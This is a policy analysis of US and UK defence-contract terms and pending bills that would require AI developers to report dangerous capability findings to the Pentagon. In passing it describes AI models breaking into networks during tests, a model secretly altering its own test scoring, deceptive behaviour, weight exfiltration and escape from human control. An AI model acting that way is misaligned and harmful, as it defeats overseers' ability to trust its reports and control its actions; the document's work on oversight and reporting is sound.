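"Frontier AI model performance" is broad enough to include the researcher's result. But the text The Intercept quotes joins the subjects with "or", so a company could give a useful briefing on future trends, never mention the test, and argue that it had kept its promise. None of the terms in the article sets a deadline in days or requires a briefing after a surprising result.

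The commitment to risk forecasting covers the result more directly, because it concerns the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features", which plainly include models the company has not yet released. If the researcher's company had a forecasting session next week, it could hardly leave out her result without defeating the purpose of the session. But the terms in the article would not oblige the company to arrange another session if the last one was yesterday. A company willing to report early could still propose an extra technical exchange meeting under the agreements, without first having to decide whether any rule requires a report.

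The full agreements may be stricter than the public text. Later versions added deliverables whose descriptions the government redacted, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no counterpart to the redacted "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent classified-network papers when it published in September. Readers therefore cannot tell from the public text whether Google and xAI have oversight terms, or whether OpenAI's terms include a deadline.

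Another redacted passage may be just as relevant. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a modification, labelled P00003, that would have OpenAI test, evaluate and refine "mission models". The document defines these as models built for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. The February 27 amendment has a task with the same heading, but DoD redacted all the text beneath it. If OpenAI must deliver the results of this testing, DoD would routinely receive some capability findings. Such tests could also reveal more than tests of commercial models, because a model that refuses to attack a network gives little sign of how well it could do so.

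OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the language about refusals. It told The Intercept that the document was an earlier DoD draft and that the final agreement does not contain the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final text. DoD also says that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase. The dispute is about refusals, not reporting, but a company's test team could also mistake a draft for the signed agreement and rely on it for a deadline. The team should get the signed version and every later amendment from the person who manages the contract.

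According to OpenAI, cleared safety and alignment researchers stay involved alongside the engineers it places with the military. If these employees notice a model behaving strangely, they might not be allowed to describe it to uncleared colleagues, including those best able to explain it. A company with such staff should agree with DoD in advance on how they can raise a technical concern without disclosing the military task that revealed it.

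### GSA's draft AI clause

DoD sometimes buys through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for federal agencies to order from. GSA has drafted a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSAR 552.239-7001, 2026), for its solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. The clause would affect defence suppliers whose models DoD ordered through GSA, but it would not automatically apply to an OTA that DoD negotiated itself.

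GSA put the draft out for comment on 6 March 2026 and later extended the comment period, according to Cloud Publica, a website critical of the proposal. The same site reports that Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University Law School called it "governance by sledgehammer". Critics object partly because the clause would override a developer's own terms wherever the two conflicted. The draft is not binding, and GSA can change the wording before a contracting officer puts it in a contract, so a company should work from the version in its own solicitation.

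The March draft would require the contractor or the AI provider to report any confirmed or suspected incident to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and to the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovery. Daily updates would follow until the incident was resolved. If these requirements conflicted with the incident procedures of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, the FedRAMP procedures would apply.

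The draft takes its definition of an incident from a federal information security law. The law defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes information or an information system, or one that violates or imminently threatens to violate law, security policies or acceptable use policies. The researcher's authorized test does neither. If her model had left the practice network and entered the company's payroll system, it would probably have violated the company's security policy, and the company would have had to report it. The DFARS clause would not cover that event unless the payroll system held defence information or the event impaired the company's critical support for DoD.

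On its face, the draft's 72-hour duty applies whether or not an incident affects government data, but its duty to preserve logs applies only when one does. The contractor would have to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days "from a security incident", whereas DFARS counts the 90 days from the report. If a company discovered a break-in 60 days after it happened, the draft would require it to keep the evidence for only another 30 days. A company subject to both clauses should keep the evidence until the later date.

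Another paragraph of the draft comes much closer to covering capability findings. The contractor would have seven calendar days to notify the government after identifying a change to the AI service that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The notice would describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any new limitations or negative effects. If the contractor's tests showed that an update had made a deployed model more likely to ignore its instructions, the contractor would probably have to give notice.

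The researcher's result fits the draft clause less easily, because a model that has become better at attacking networks may have exactly the same guardrails as before. The new version was also still in the laboratory, so it had not changed any service that the government used. The sentence in the draft then refers to effects on lawful use and on the performance or truthfulness of outputs. If those words qualify everything before them, the company would have to report a weaker guardrail only when it affected one of these things. It would not have to report a change that made the model more useful to attackers but left its ordinary answers as good as before. The final version of the clause should make clear whether those words qualify the whole sentence.

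The government would also have ways to find capabilities without waiting for a notice. The contractor would have to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a major new version for at least 30 days before it replaced the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. The government could run its own tests on the deployed system at any time and would not have to share the results. It could also request existing commercial documentation, including system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. The researcher's unpublished test log would probably not count as commercial documentation.

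A developer might see less under this clause than it does with commercial customers, because the draft would allow the developer's employees to read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The contractor would also have to give officials a way to raise operational concerns without first classifying them as incidents. That could be very useful for capability findings, since an official who sees a model do something odd may not know whether it is an incident.

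Many government orders go through a reseller, and the draft would make the reseller responsible for the developer's compliance. To report incidents within 72 hours, the reseller would need a shorter deadline in its own contract with the developer. The draft would also let the parties to an order revise some paragraphs by agreement, including the one that contains the seven-day notice but not the one that contains the 72-hour incident duty.

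### The British cyber clause

The UK Ministry of Defence's nearest equivalent to the DFARS clause is DEFCON 658, one of its standard contract conditions. It covers electronic information that the ministry wants protected and that could identify a British military capability, activity or person. A contractor must notify the ministry in writing immediately once it knows or believes that a cyber security incident has or may have occurred. It gives initial details first and adds more as they become available. An incident includes an act or event that may lead to unauthorized access to a system holding the protected information, so the condition could cover a model's own attempt to enter such a system. An attack on a practice network with no ministry information on it would fall outside the condition, as it does under DFARS.

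### The terms compared

The last column of the table refers to a capability finding with no accompanying incident, such as the researcher's result.

| Clause | Event covered | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover a capability finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Cyber incident affecting a covered unclassified system, the defence information on it, or operationally critical support | 72 hours from discovery | DoD, through DIBNet | No |
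| FAR 52.227-11 | Invention made in performing the contract | Two months from the inventor's written disclosure to the company's patent staff | Contracting officer | Seldom; the method behind the capability may qualify |
| Patent terms in DARPA's model OTA | Invention made in performing the agreement | Four months from the same internal disclosure | DARPA | Seldom, for the same reason |
| Progress, test and milestone reports | Whatever the deliverables list or milestone specifies | Scheduled dates, often monthly or quarterly | Officials named in the contract | Yes, if the work and the model version are within the contract |
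| 2025 OTAs: information sharing and risk forecasting | Briefings on model performance, uses or trends; forecasts of risks from coming models | No deadline in the terms made public | DoD, including CDAO | Within the subject matter, but a finding does not itself create a duty in the public terms |
| GSAR 552.239-7001, March 2026 draft: incidents | Confirmed or suspected information security incident | 72 hours from discovery, then daily updates | CISA, the contracting officer and other government contacts | No |
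| GSAR 552.239-7001, March 2026 draft: service changes | Change that materially increases bias or weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints | Seven calendar days from identifying the change | The government | Sometimes, if the finding shows that a service change weakened a safeguard |
| DEFCON 658 | Actual or possible cyber security incident involving protected ministry information | Immediately on knowing or believing that one may have happened | UK Ministry of Defence | No |

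## Bills that would require reports of model behaviour

Two bills in the US Senate would require some defence contractors to tell DoD about a model's dangerous abilities even when nothing has gone wrong. Senator Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) in June 2026. In September, she and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601). Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Neither will bind companies unless Congress enacts it, alone or as part of a larger act.

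### The defence authorization act for fiscal 2027

By early December 2026, Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy act. Huber (2026) described the talks as ongoing in a newspaper column of 28 November, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* Without a final text, nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the act will require AI contractors to report anything.

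On 4 June, the House Armed Services Committee voted 44 to 12 to approve a version of the act that would set up a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the programme would identify, track, analyse and fix problems from an AI system's development through to its operation. That description gives the work to DoD and mentions no duty for contractors, although DoD could hardly track problems in development without asking the developers. The House amended the bill during two days of debate before passing it in July, so the final act may differ from the committee's version.

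Negotiators can also add provisions that neither chamber has passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a late push to add stricter controls on chip exports to the year-end bill, after a scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia. A reporting duty for AI contractors could be added just as late, probably without the title of its original bill. A company checking the final act should therefore search for the bill numbers and for phrases such as "covered incident", "frontier artificial intelligence model" and "covered artificial intelligence contractor".

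Both Senate bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the final act includes them. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, possibly with different wording. The November elections gave Democrats majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues, so Gillibrand will have more influence over what the Senate considers. President Trump could still veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

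### Who S. 4656 would cover

S. 4656 would impose its reporting duty through contracts. Section 5 of the U.S. Senate text directs the Secretary of Defense to put a reporting clause in every "covered contract" that DoD signs 30 days or more after enactment, and to add the clause to older contracts within 90 days of enactment. A covered contract is any contract, order or "other agreement" for developing, training, fine-tuning, evaluating, hosting, integrating or supplying AI for DoD's use. This definition is broad enough to include other transaction agreements, so a company could not avoid the clause by negotiating one.

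The duty to report falls only on a company that develops or provides a frontier model to DoD. A laboratory that DoD hires to test somebody else's model would have a covered contract but probably no duty to report. A cloud company that supplies a developer's model on its own servers probably "provides" it. Whether the developer must also report is less clear, because section 5 does not mention subcontractors. If the developer has no agreement with DoD, the cloud company would be wise to write the reporting duty, with a shorter deadline, into the subcontract.

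The Secretary would also decide which models count as frontier models by designating those with "significant national security relevance" because of their scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. The Secretary would first consult DoD's chief AI officer and, as appropriate, the Secretary of Commerce. The bill has no threshold for size or computing power, so DoD could keep up with the technology without waiting for Congress to amend a number. But the bill sets no date for the designations, and if the Secretary made none, no company would have to report, even if its contract included the clause.

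A company that qualifies would have to report on more than the model it sells to DoD. The clause would cover incidents relating to any AI model or system that the contractor has "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", and section 5 does not limit this to versions that DoD uses or work that DoD pays for. A finding about an unreleased commercial model would be reportable if it met the definition of a covered incident. Most contract terms now in force exclude such a finding, including the one in the researcher's case.

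### The seven kinds of covered incident

Section 2(5) of the bill defines a covered incident in seven lettered items.

| Item | What it covers | Contractor's deadline for an initial report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, including a model's own attempt to copy weights out or break into systems that hold them; also credible evidence of attempts or material vulnerabilities | 72 hours |
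| B | Attempts by a foreign adversary, or a person acting for one, to obtain or influence sensitive AI information, systems or intellectual property, including through insiders | 72 hours |
| C | A compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain that could reasonably affect the model or system DoD receives | 72 hours |
| D | Poisoning or unauthorized alteration of training data, saved versions of a model, its standing instructions, safety filters, monitoring systems or evaluations | 72 hours |
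| E | Discovery of a material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls that could permit unauthorized changes to a model, or its extraction, degradation or misuse | 7 days |
| F | Materially concerning model behaviour that the company has not already disclosed to DoD | 7 days |
| G | Any incident that the Secretary decides DoD needs to hear about promptly, for the sake of national security or its own operations | None stated |

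Only item F covers capability findings directly. Its examples include a material increase in a model's capability for cyber offence, as well as exploitation, getting around safeguards, deceptive behaviour, and capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons. They also include automated research and development in national security fields, automated research towards more powerful AI systems, and unauthorized autonomous action. Item F also covers any other behaviour that poses a significant risk to national security or to DoD's operations, personnel or systems.

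The bill calls everything that must be reported an "incident", including a model becoming much better at attacking networks, even if it has not attacked anyone. Item F also does not exclude tests. The New York text and the FRONTIER Act exclude deception that a developer deliberately provokes in an evaluation, but S. 4656 has no such exception. Planned evaluations would therefore become a main source of reports to DoD, which makes sense if the purpose is early warning. Companies would need to check their evaluation results for reportable findings, at least on the subjects that item F lists.

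The bill exempts behaviour "previously disclosed to the Department" but does not specify which official must have heard about it, or in how much detail. A company that mentioned a new cyber skill at a briefing under its 2025 agreement could argue that it had already disclosed the skill. Its argument would be much weaker if it had only published a sentence about the skill in a system card, because it's possible that nobody at DoD read it. A dated written notice to a named official would avoid the dispute.

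Several items overlap, which affects the deadline. A flaw that would let an outsider copy a model's weights falls under item E, which would give the company seven days to report a vulnerability that could permit extraction. It may also fall under item A, which would require the company to report credible evidence of a material vulnerability relating to theft of weights within 72 hours. A model that secretly changes the scoring of its own test could fall under both item F, on deceptive behaviour, and item D, on altered evaluations, which does not require a human culprit. Unless DoD's guidance settled these cases, a cautious company would have to report both within 72 hours.

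The 72 hours run from discovery of the incident. The seven days run from when the contractor discovers a behaviour that DoD's guidance specifies, or one that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. Item G has no deadline for the contractor, and the bill does not explain how a company would learn that the Secretary had made a determination. DoD could fill the gap in its guidance, which must cover reporting procedures and timelines. The contractor would also have to send updates on every kind of covered incident as material new information became available.

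### Where the reports would go

A contractor would send its initial report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees DoD's technology programmes. The Secretary would then pass it to the contracting officer, CDAO, DoD's Chief Information Officer, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, and the head of US Cyber Command. Section 5 sets no deadline for passing it on. The section also preserves every other reporting duty, so a company whose contract requires notice to the contracting officer would still have to send that notice itself.

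The list of recipients matters to a developer that would help DoD defend itself but not attack others, because Cyber Command conducts offensive operations as well as defending military networks. Under the bill, a report that a model can break into networks would go both to people who might use the model and to people who need protection from it. The bill requires DoD to have procedures to prevent disclosure of classified information, trade secrets and vulnerability details in the reports, but these procedures do not restrict what DoD may do with a capability it learns about.

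The Secretary would have to notify the House and Senate Armed Services committees within seven days of receiving an initial report or of DoD's own discovery of a covered incident. If the contractor used its full seven days to report, the committees could learn of a finding up to 14 days after the contractor's reporting period began. The Secretary would have to send the notice even if no one had confirmed the finding, and updates would follow as information came in. The provision mistakenly refers to initial reports "under subsection (b)", which concerns guidance, although the reporting duty is in subsection (c).

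The guidance would be due 90 days after enactment. It would have to include examples of covered incidents and factors for deciding whether something is material, and DoD would have to consult its chief AI officer and the NSA centre when writing it. Good examples would help a lot to make item F workable, because much of the item depends on the word "material", which the bill does not define. However, new contracts would contain the clause from day 30, so a company could be under the duty for as long as 60 days without guidance. During that time, it would have to rely on its own idea of what a reasonable person would think.

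### S. 5601 and the largest contractors

S. 5601 would cover a narrower group of companies and require more routine information from them. The senators introduced it on 29 September, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), a news site that summarized the official text. The bill would require the Secretary to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment, so its detailed duties could take twice as long to appear as the guidance under S. 4656.

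The bill covers only companies that meet two conditions. The company must have entered, or be seeking to enter, DoD contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, including spending by affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did.

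The contract threshold would cover most large suppliers but may be awkward to apply. The 2025 awards, for example, have a ceiling of $200 million each but no guaranteed total. If the regulations counted the ceiling, each of the four developers would meet the threshold with that award alone. If they counted only money that DoD had committed, some might not. The research test is easier to predict, and it covers more companies than it first appears to. A software company that spends little on research but has a $150 million contract for a tool built on a frontier developer's model would be covered. A small specialist with a $20 million contract for a very capable hacking model would not be covered, whereas the Secretary could bring that specialist under S. 4656 by designating its model.

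Companies covered by the bill would describe their policies on vetting staff, controlling access, securing their supply chains and preventing theft of weights. They would also report known or suspected material incidents such as espionage, theft and sabotage. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, they would submit this information with any bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. A company that uses someone else's model would need the developer's cooperation to report honestly, because it may know nothing about the developer's staff or tests.

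Vincent (2026), in the DefenseScoop news article *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, gives a wider account of what companies would disclose, including past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviour. A model that attacks a practice network on a researcher's instructions has neither evaded a safeguard nor acted unprompted, so this result would be covered only if it counted as other concerning behaviour. S. 4656 is clearer on this point because it names increased capability for cyber offence.

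The two press accounts also differ on deadlines. Both give 72 hours for reporting the gravest matters, which Vincent describes as national security incidents, such as theft of model weights, and The Vanguard USA describes as any information, incident or development that presents an acute national security risk. Vincent adds a seven-day deadline for reporting material vulnerabilities or worrying model conduct, counted from the discovery that the issue is material. The Vanguard USA mentions seven days only as the Secretary's deadline for telling the Armed Services committees about a 72-hour notice.

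Vincent is probably right that the seven-day duty exists. A short summary can easily omit a provision, and she words the starting point differently from S. 4656, so she is less likely to have confused the two bills. But a compliance team should take the deadline from the bill on GovInfo, the government's publications site, rather than from either article. The seven-day duty would require a company to report worrying behaviour within a week of finding it material. Without that duty, the company might not mention the behaviour until its next certification, as much as 90 days later, unless the risk was acute enough for the 72-hour rule.

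### Voluntary proposals in the House and Senate

In the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a much milder approach to the same security worries. His amendment to the House's defence bill would give the Secretary 180 days to issue voluntary guidance on insider threats, espionage and other risks from people with access to sensitive AI systems. DoD would assess those risks and update the guidance within a year of enactment, and report to Congress by 1 July 2028.

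Jackson's definition of a contractor has no spending threshold. It covers any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI systems for DoD and has access to the systems, models or related technical information. The definition can be this broad because the amendment would impose no duties on contractors. It expressly provides that they do not have to adopt any measure in the guidance, and it does not require them to report incidents or model behaviour. The amendment may not end up in the bill, but even if the final act contained Jackson's section word for word, the researcher's company would not have to report anything new. S. 5601 would combine voluntary guidance of this type with mandatory reports.

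In the Senate, Banks supported another voluntary measure, this time with Senator Adam Schiff. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July prints their amendment to the Senate's defence bill. Senators left it "on the table", available for a later vote. The amendment would protect companies from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, when they share information in good faith about AI security risks. Its definition of a risk covers the "potential" of a model to help substantially with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, or to escape human control. Companies could therefore discuss a capability finding with each other before any harm occurred.

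The amendment would let companies agree to delay a model because of such a risk, but only if they first told the Attorney General in writing what the risk was. A federal official would then learn of a capability finding, but DoD might not, because the Attorney General could use the notice only to decide whether to seek a court order against companies abusing the exemption. The amendment would also exempt the notice from public records requests. Section 5 of S. 4656 has no equivalent exemption, so a contractor would have to rely on the existing ones for classified information and trade secrets.

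Two proposals outside defence policy could give AI developers other government offices to notify, whether or not they have defence contracts. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), introduced on 21 July, would set up a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

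### The reporting rule of 2023

The federal government has required reports of AI test results before. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of very large models. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies for that purpose.

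Developers had to report their training plans, the security of their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities or flaws. Until the government issued standards for such tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and on a model's ability to copy itself. The researcher's result would have fitted the software vulnerabilities category fairly well if her model had passed the computing threshold and her practice attack had counted as a red-team test.

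Unlike S. 4656, the order applied whether or not a company sold anything to the government. It also had companies report to Commerce, and on a schedule rather than within a set time after finding something. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finalized the rule.

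A duty in a statute would be harder to remove, because Congress would have to repeal it. A clause already in a contract would also remain until the parties changed it. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reported that the House added a reauthorization of the Defense Production Act through 2031 to its defence bill. If that provision survives, a later president could also try to use the act to require reports, as Biden did.

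Trump has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026, the day Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, he signed Executive Order 14409. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly review of policy in Washington, the order invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a broader release. Whether a model qualifies depends on classified thresholds for its cyber capabilities. DoD helps develop the tests through the NSA, so part of the department could discover a new capability without a report from the developer. But a company can decline, and the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance of models.

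### The case for compulsory reports, and the objections

The sponsors of S. 5601 support it for different reasons. Gillibrand told Vincent that DoD was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", and that the results could be catastrophic for national security. Banks emphasized foreign adversaries who want to steal American technology, and said the bill would give DoD "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Vincent also describes a broader aim of using DoD's buying power to enforce safety standards before Congress agrees on rules for the whole industry.

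Banks's argument is strong for theft and espionage, where DoD may be able to help catch the culprit and has an obvious interest in knowing quickly. It is weaker for reports of a model's new abilities, since a model can become dangerous without theft or espionage. Gillibrand makes a better argument for those reports, which is that DoD cannot set sensible limits on a model if it is unaware of an ability the developer knows about. This argument is most persuasive for models that DoD already uses or is about to receive, and weaker for an experimental model that may never leave the laboratory.

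A developer could reasonably object that S. 4656 does not account for this difference. A modest DoD contract would require the developer to report on its entire research programme, including work for commercial customers. Congress could reduce the burden by limiting item F to models that DoD uses or that the company plans to release. That would reduce early warning somewhat, because a capability often appears in an internal model before the company has decided what to do with the model.

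The administration has a different reason to resist. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that in June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Officials may see another mandatory process as an obstacle to that. This is a stronger objection to S. 4656 as a whole than to its reporting section. Other parts of the bill would require senior approval before DoD deployed AI for high-consequence uses, and restrict domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The reporting section, Section 5, would not stop DoD from using a model while it considered a report.

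Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing in response to Trump's June order, according to the same roundup. This would partly address Khlaaf's complaint about companies that report on themselves, because someone other than the developer would also decide what to look for. A duty to report would still be needed, since the developer's staff work with a model for months before an outside tester sees it.

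Both bills would also create a collection of documents that foreign intelligence services would want to read. Under S. 4656, a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could go to at least seven offices in DoD, and a summary to two congressional committees. The bill requires the Secretary to protect the reports but lets DoD choose the methods. A company could limit the risk by keeping the initial report short and offering to show the full test logs in a secure setting, if the final rules allowed it.

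## Deciding whether a finding is reportable

Under S. 4656, a company would have to decide whether a test result was "materially concerning", and the bill does not define the phrase. The decision is easier if staff break it into five smaller questions and ask them in a fixed order:

1. Is the finding a capability, a behaviour or an incident?
2. Which domain does it concern?
3. If it is an increase, what is the baseline?
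4. Has the company already disclosed it to DoD?
5. Would it change a decision that DoD has to make?

The first question is what kind of finding it is, because the answer can cut the reporting deadline from seven days to 72 hours and make some of the later questions irrelevant. This section uses the text of S. 4656 because it covers capability findings more directly than anything in force. It is still a bill, so a company should also answer these questions under the contracts it has signed.

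### What each question settles

A capability is something a model can do when asked, while a behaviour is something it does unasked or against its instructions. An incident may reveal either. Because the bill uses "incident" for all three, staff should describe what happened in ordinary language and then look for the matching item, starting with the four that have a 72-hour deadline: theft of weights, foreign approaches, supply chain compromises and tampering (items A to D).

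A company should not classify an event by its cause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. The letter, which the company later walked back, attributed its models' break-ins to misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals. A faulty setup may well explain how a model reached a real network, but the model still broke in. Item F covers unauthorized autonomous action whatever the model's goals, so the break-in would be reportable even if the company had found the configuration error.

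Item F lists particular subjects, such as cyber offence. For a finding on any other subject, the company has to show a significant risk to national security or to DoD. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, so a finding about them would have to pose such a risk or qualify as automated research in a national security field.

The baseline matters most for cyber findings, because the bill refers to "materially increased capability" only there. Suppose a new model completes 60% of a set of network attacks. Its predecessor completed 50%, the older version that DoD uses completed 20%, and a rival's public model completes 62%. The increase is 10 points, 40 points or nothing, depending on the comparison, and the bill does not specify which to use. The most defensible baseline is the last result the company disclosed to DoD, because a report is supposed to correct what DoD believes. This baseline also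 keeps a series of small increases from adding up to a large one unnoticed. Five updates of 8 points each add 40 points, though no single update may look material. The rival's score suggests how soon others will have the same ability, but it doesn't measure what the model on DoD's own network can do.

For chemical and biological weapons, item F refers only to "capabilities related to" them. Read literally, that could include explaining how a nerve agent affects the body, as pharmacology textbooks do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft by Representative Moran that would have developers report to the Secretary of Commerce, has a better baseline. It covers help to people who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities". A company applying S. 4656 could sensibly make the same comparison when deciding whether a finding is materially concerning.

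Earlier disclosure excuses a company from reporting only under item F. The exemption covers "such behavior", and a company should read those words narrowly. Telling DoD that a model can find flaws in software does not disclose that it can break into a network unaided, and disclosing a success rate of 20% does not cover a later rate of 80%. A register of what the company has told DoD, with the date, model version and measured result for each disclosure, would settle most arguments about whether a finding was already disclosed and would also supply the baseline.

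The last question, about DoD's decisions, concerns materiality. The bill's "reasonable person" test resembles American securities law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that the materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Courts would not have to read S. 4656 the same way, but the approach suits capability findings, which are often uncertain too. A result with a one-in-four chance of being real could be material if it concerned attacks on military networks, while an equally uncertain result about chess could be immaterial because less is at stake.

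A company will know about some of DoD's decisions, such as whether to accept a new version, give an agent more tools or move a model to a classified network, but not others, including most decisions about operations. A company that cannot tell whether a finding would affect a decision has a reason to report it. It would have to consider the effect on decisions anyway, because the U.S. Senate text requires each report to assess the potential impact on DoD's missions, systems and "decision-making", as far as the company knows it.

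### Why "emergent" and "anomalous" are unsafe tests

Engineers often describe surprising results as emergent or anomalous, and both words can be useful if a company defines them. An emergent capability is one that nobody aimed for in training and that staff did not predict from the results of earlier or smaller models. An anomalous behaviour departs from how the model normally behaves in the same setting, so the company needs a written record of normal behaviour to distinguish an anomaly from a result that merely surprised someone.

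Whether a capability looks emergent can depend on how the company measures it. If an attack takes ten independent steps and the model must get every one right, raising its success rate at each step from 70% to 90% raises its success rate for the whole attack from about 3% to 35%. A team that records only completed attacks would see a sudden leap where one that records each step would see steady progress, even though the model and the danger it poses to a network are the same.

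"Emergent" and "anomalous" are both unsafe as legal tests because they depend on what someone expected. Suppose the researcher's company had predicted three months earlier that its next model would reach the last server. Her result would then be neither emergent nor anomalous, so a rule that used those words would not require the company to report it, even though DoD knew nothing about the prediction. Companies with better forecasts would report fewer findings, and a less scrupulous company could avoid reporting altogether by writing down a long list of predictions before each test.

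Item F avoids this problem by exempting what the company has disclosed, which both sides can check. But it is easy to reintroduce expectation as a test. Small Wars Journal (2026), in its summary of the bill, gives "unexpected cyber offense capability" as an example of what contractors must report, whereas the bill says "materially increased". A compliance team using the summary might fail to report a skill that its engineers had predicted. Surprise is still a good reason for an engineer to show a result to whoever decides what to report, as long as that person then applies the bill's wording.

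### What developers' thresholds can contribute

Frontier developers already define dangerous capabilities for their own use, and their definitions are more precise than "material". These definitions set the point at which a company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

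OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains the Critical level in discussing Astra, the first model the company placed there. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human direction. DoD could use the elements of this description in its guidance under S. 4656. A company would then record how new the flaws were, how well defended the targets were, and how much human help the model needed, instead of debating in the abstract whether a cyber skill was material.

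The researcher's result falls well short of Critical, because her model attacked a single practice copy of an office system. If "material" meant Critical, DoD would not hear about models as skilled as hers, or even considerably better ones. High would be a more sensible reference point, though even a report at that level may come too late for an official who wants to repair a network before such models are common.

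Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons distinguish help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). This distinction would help clarify the bill's vague reference to related capabilities. CB-1 should be the reporting threshold, since a model that could help an amateur make a known nerve agent would be material to DoD even if it could invent nothing new.

A company's formal decision that a model has crossed a threshold should not be the test for reporting. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, the company announced that the model did meet it. If S. 4656 had been in force and DoD had not yet heard about the August evidence, the seven-day deadline would probably have passed before the announcement.

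Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in the same month that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains its High and Critical levels, after Astra had neared the upper one. These revisions may all have good reasons, and a new version can be stricter than the old one. But if a contract defined "material" by reference to the developer's current thresholds, the developer could change its own reporting duty without DoD's agreement. The contract should instead quote the thresholds and give the date of the version quoted.

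Letting the regulated company set the threshold causes problems besides instability. DoD cannot easily compare companies, because the same test result may cross one developer's threshold and not another's. A company also has an incentive to set a threshold that its next product will not cross. Finally, developers wrote these thresholds to decide what safeguards a model needs, but DoD may need to know about capabilities that fall below them when it is about to connect a model to its own systems.

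Draft legislation from Anthropic shows how high a threshold for harm a company may propose. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, the government could block a model only if the threatened harm was foreseeable and imminent, and exceeded either $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the bill would regulate Anthropic itself, but also finds the clause similar to one in a California law, SB 53. An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies "sensible".

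A high threshold is easier to justify for blocking a product than for reporting a finding, because a mistaken ban does far more harm than an unnecessary report. Anthropic's figures would be almost unusable as a reporting test, because the researcher can count the servers her model reached but has no way to convert that number into dollars of damage.

The companies' own thresholds are also useful, since the companies have more experience of testing these models than most government offices. DoD could count a finding as material if it showed that a model had crossed, or might well have crossed, its developer's threshold. A finding below the threshold would still have to go through the five questions.

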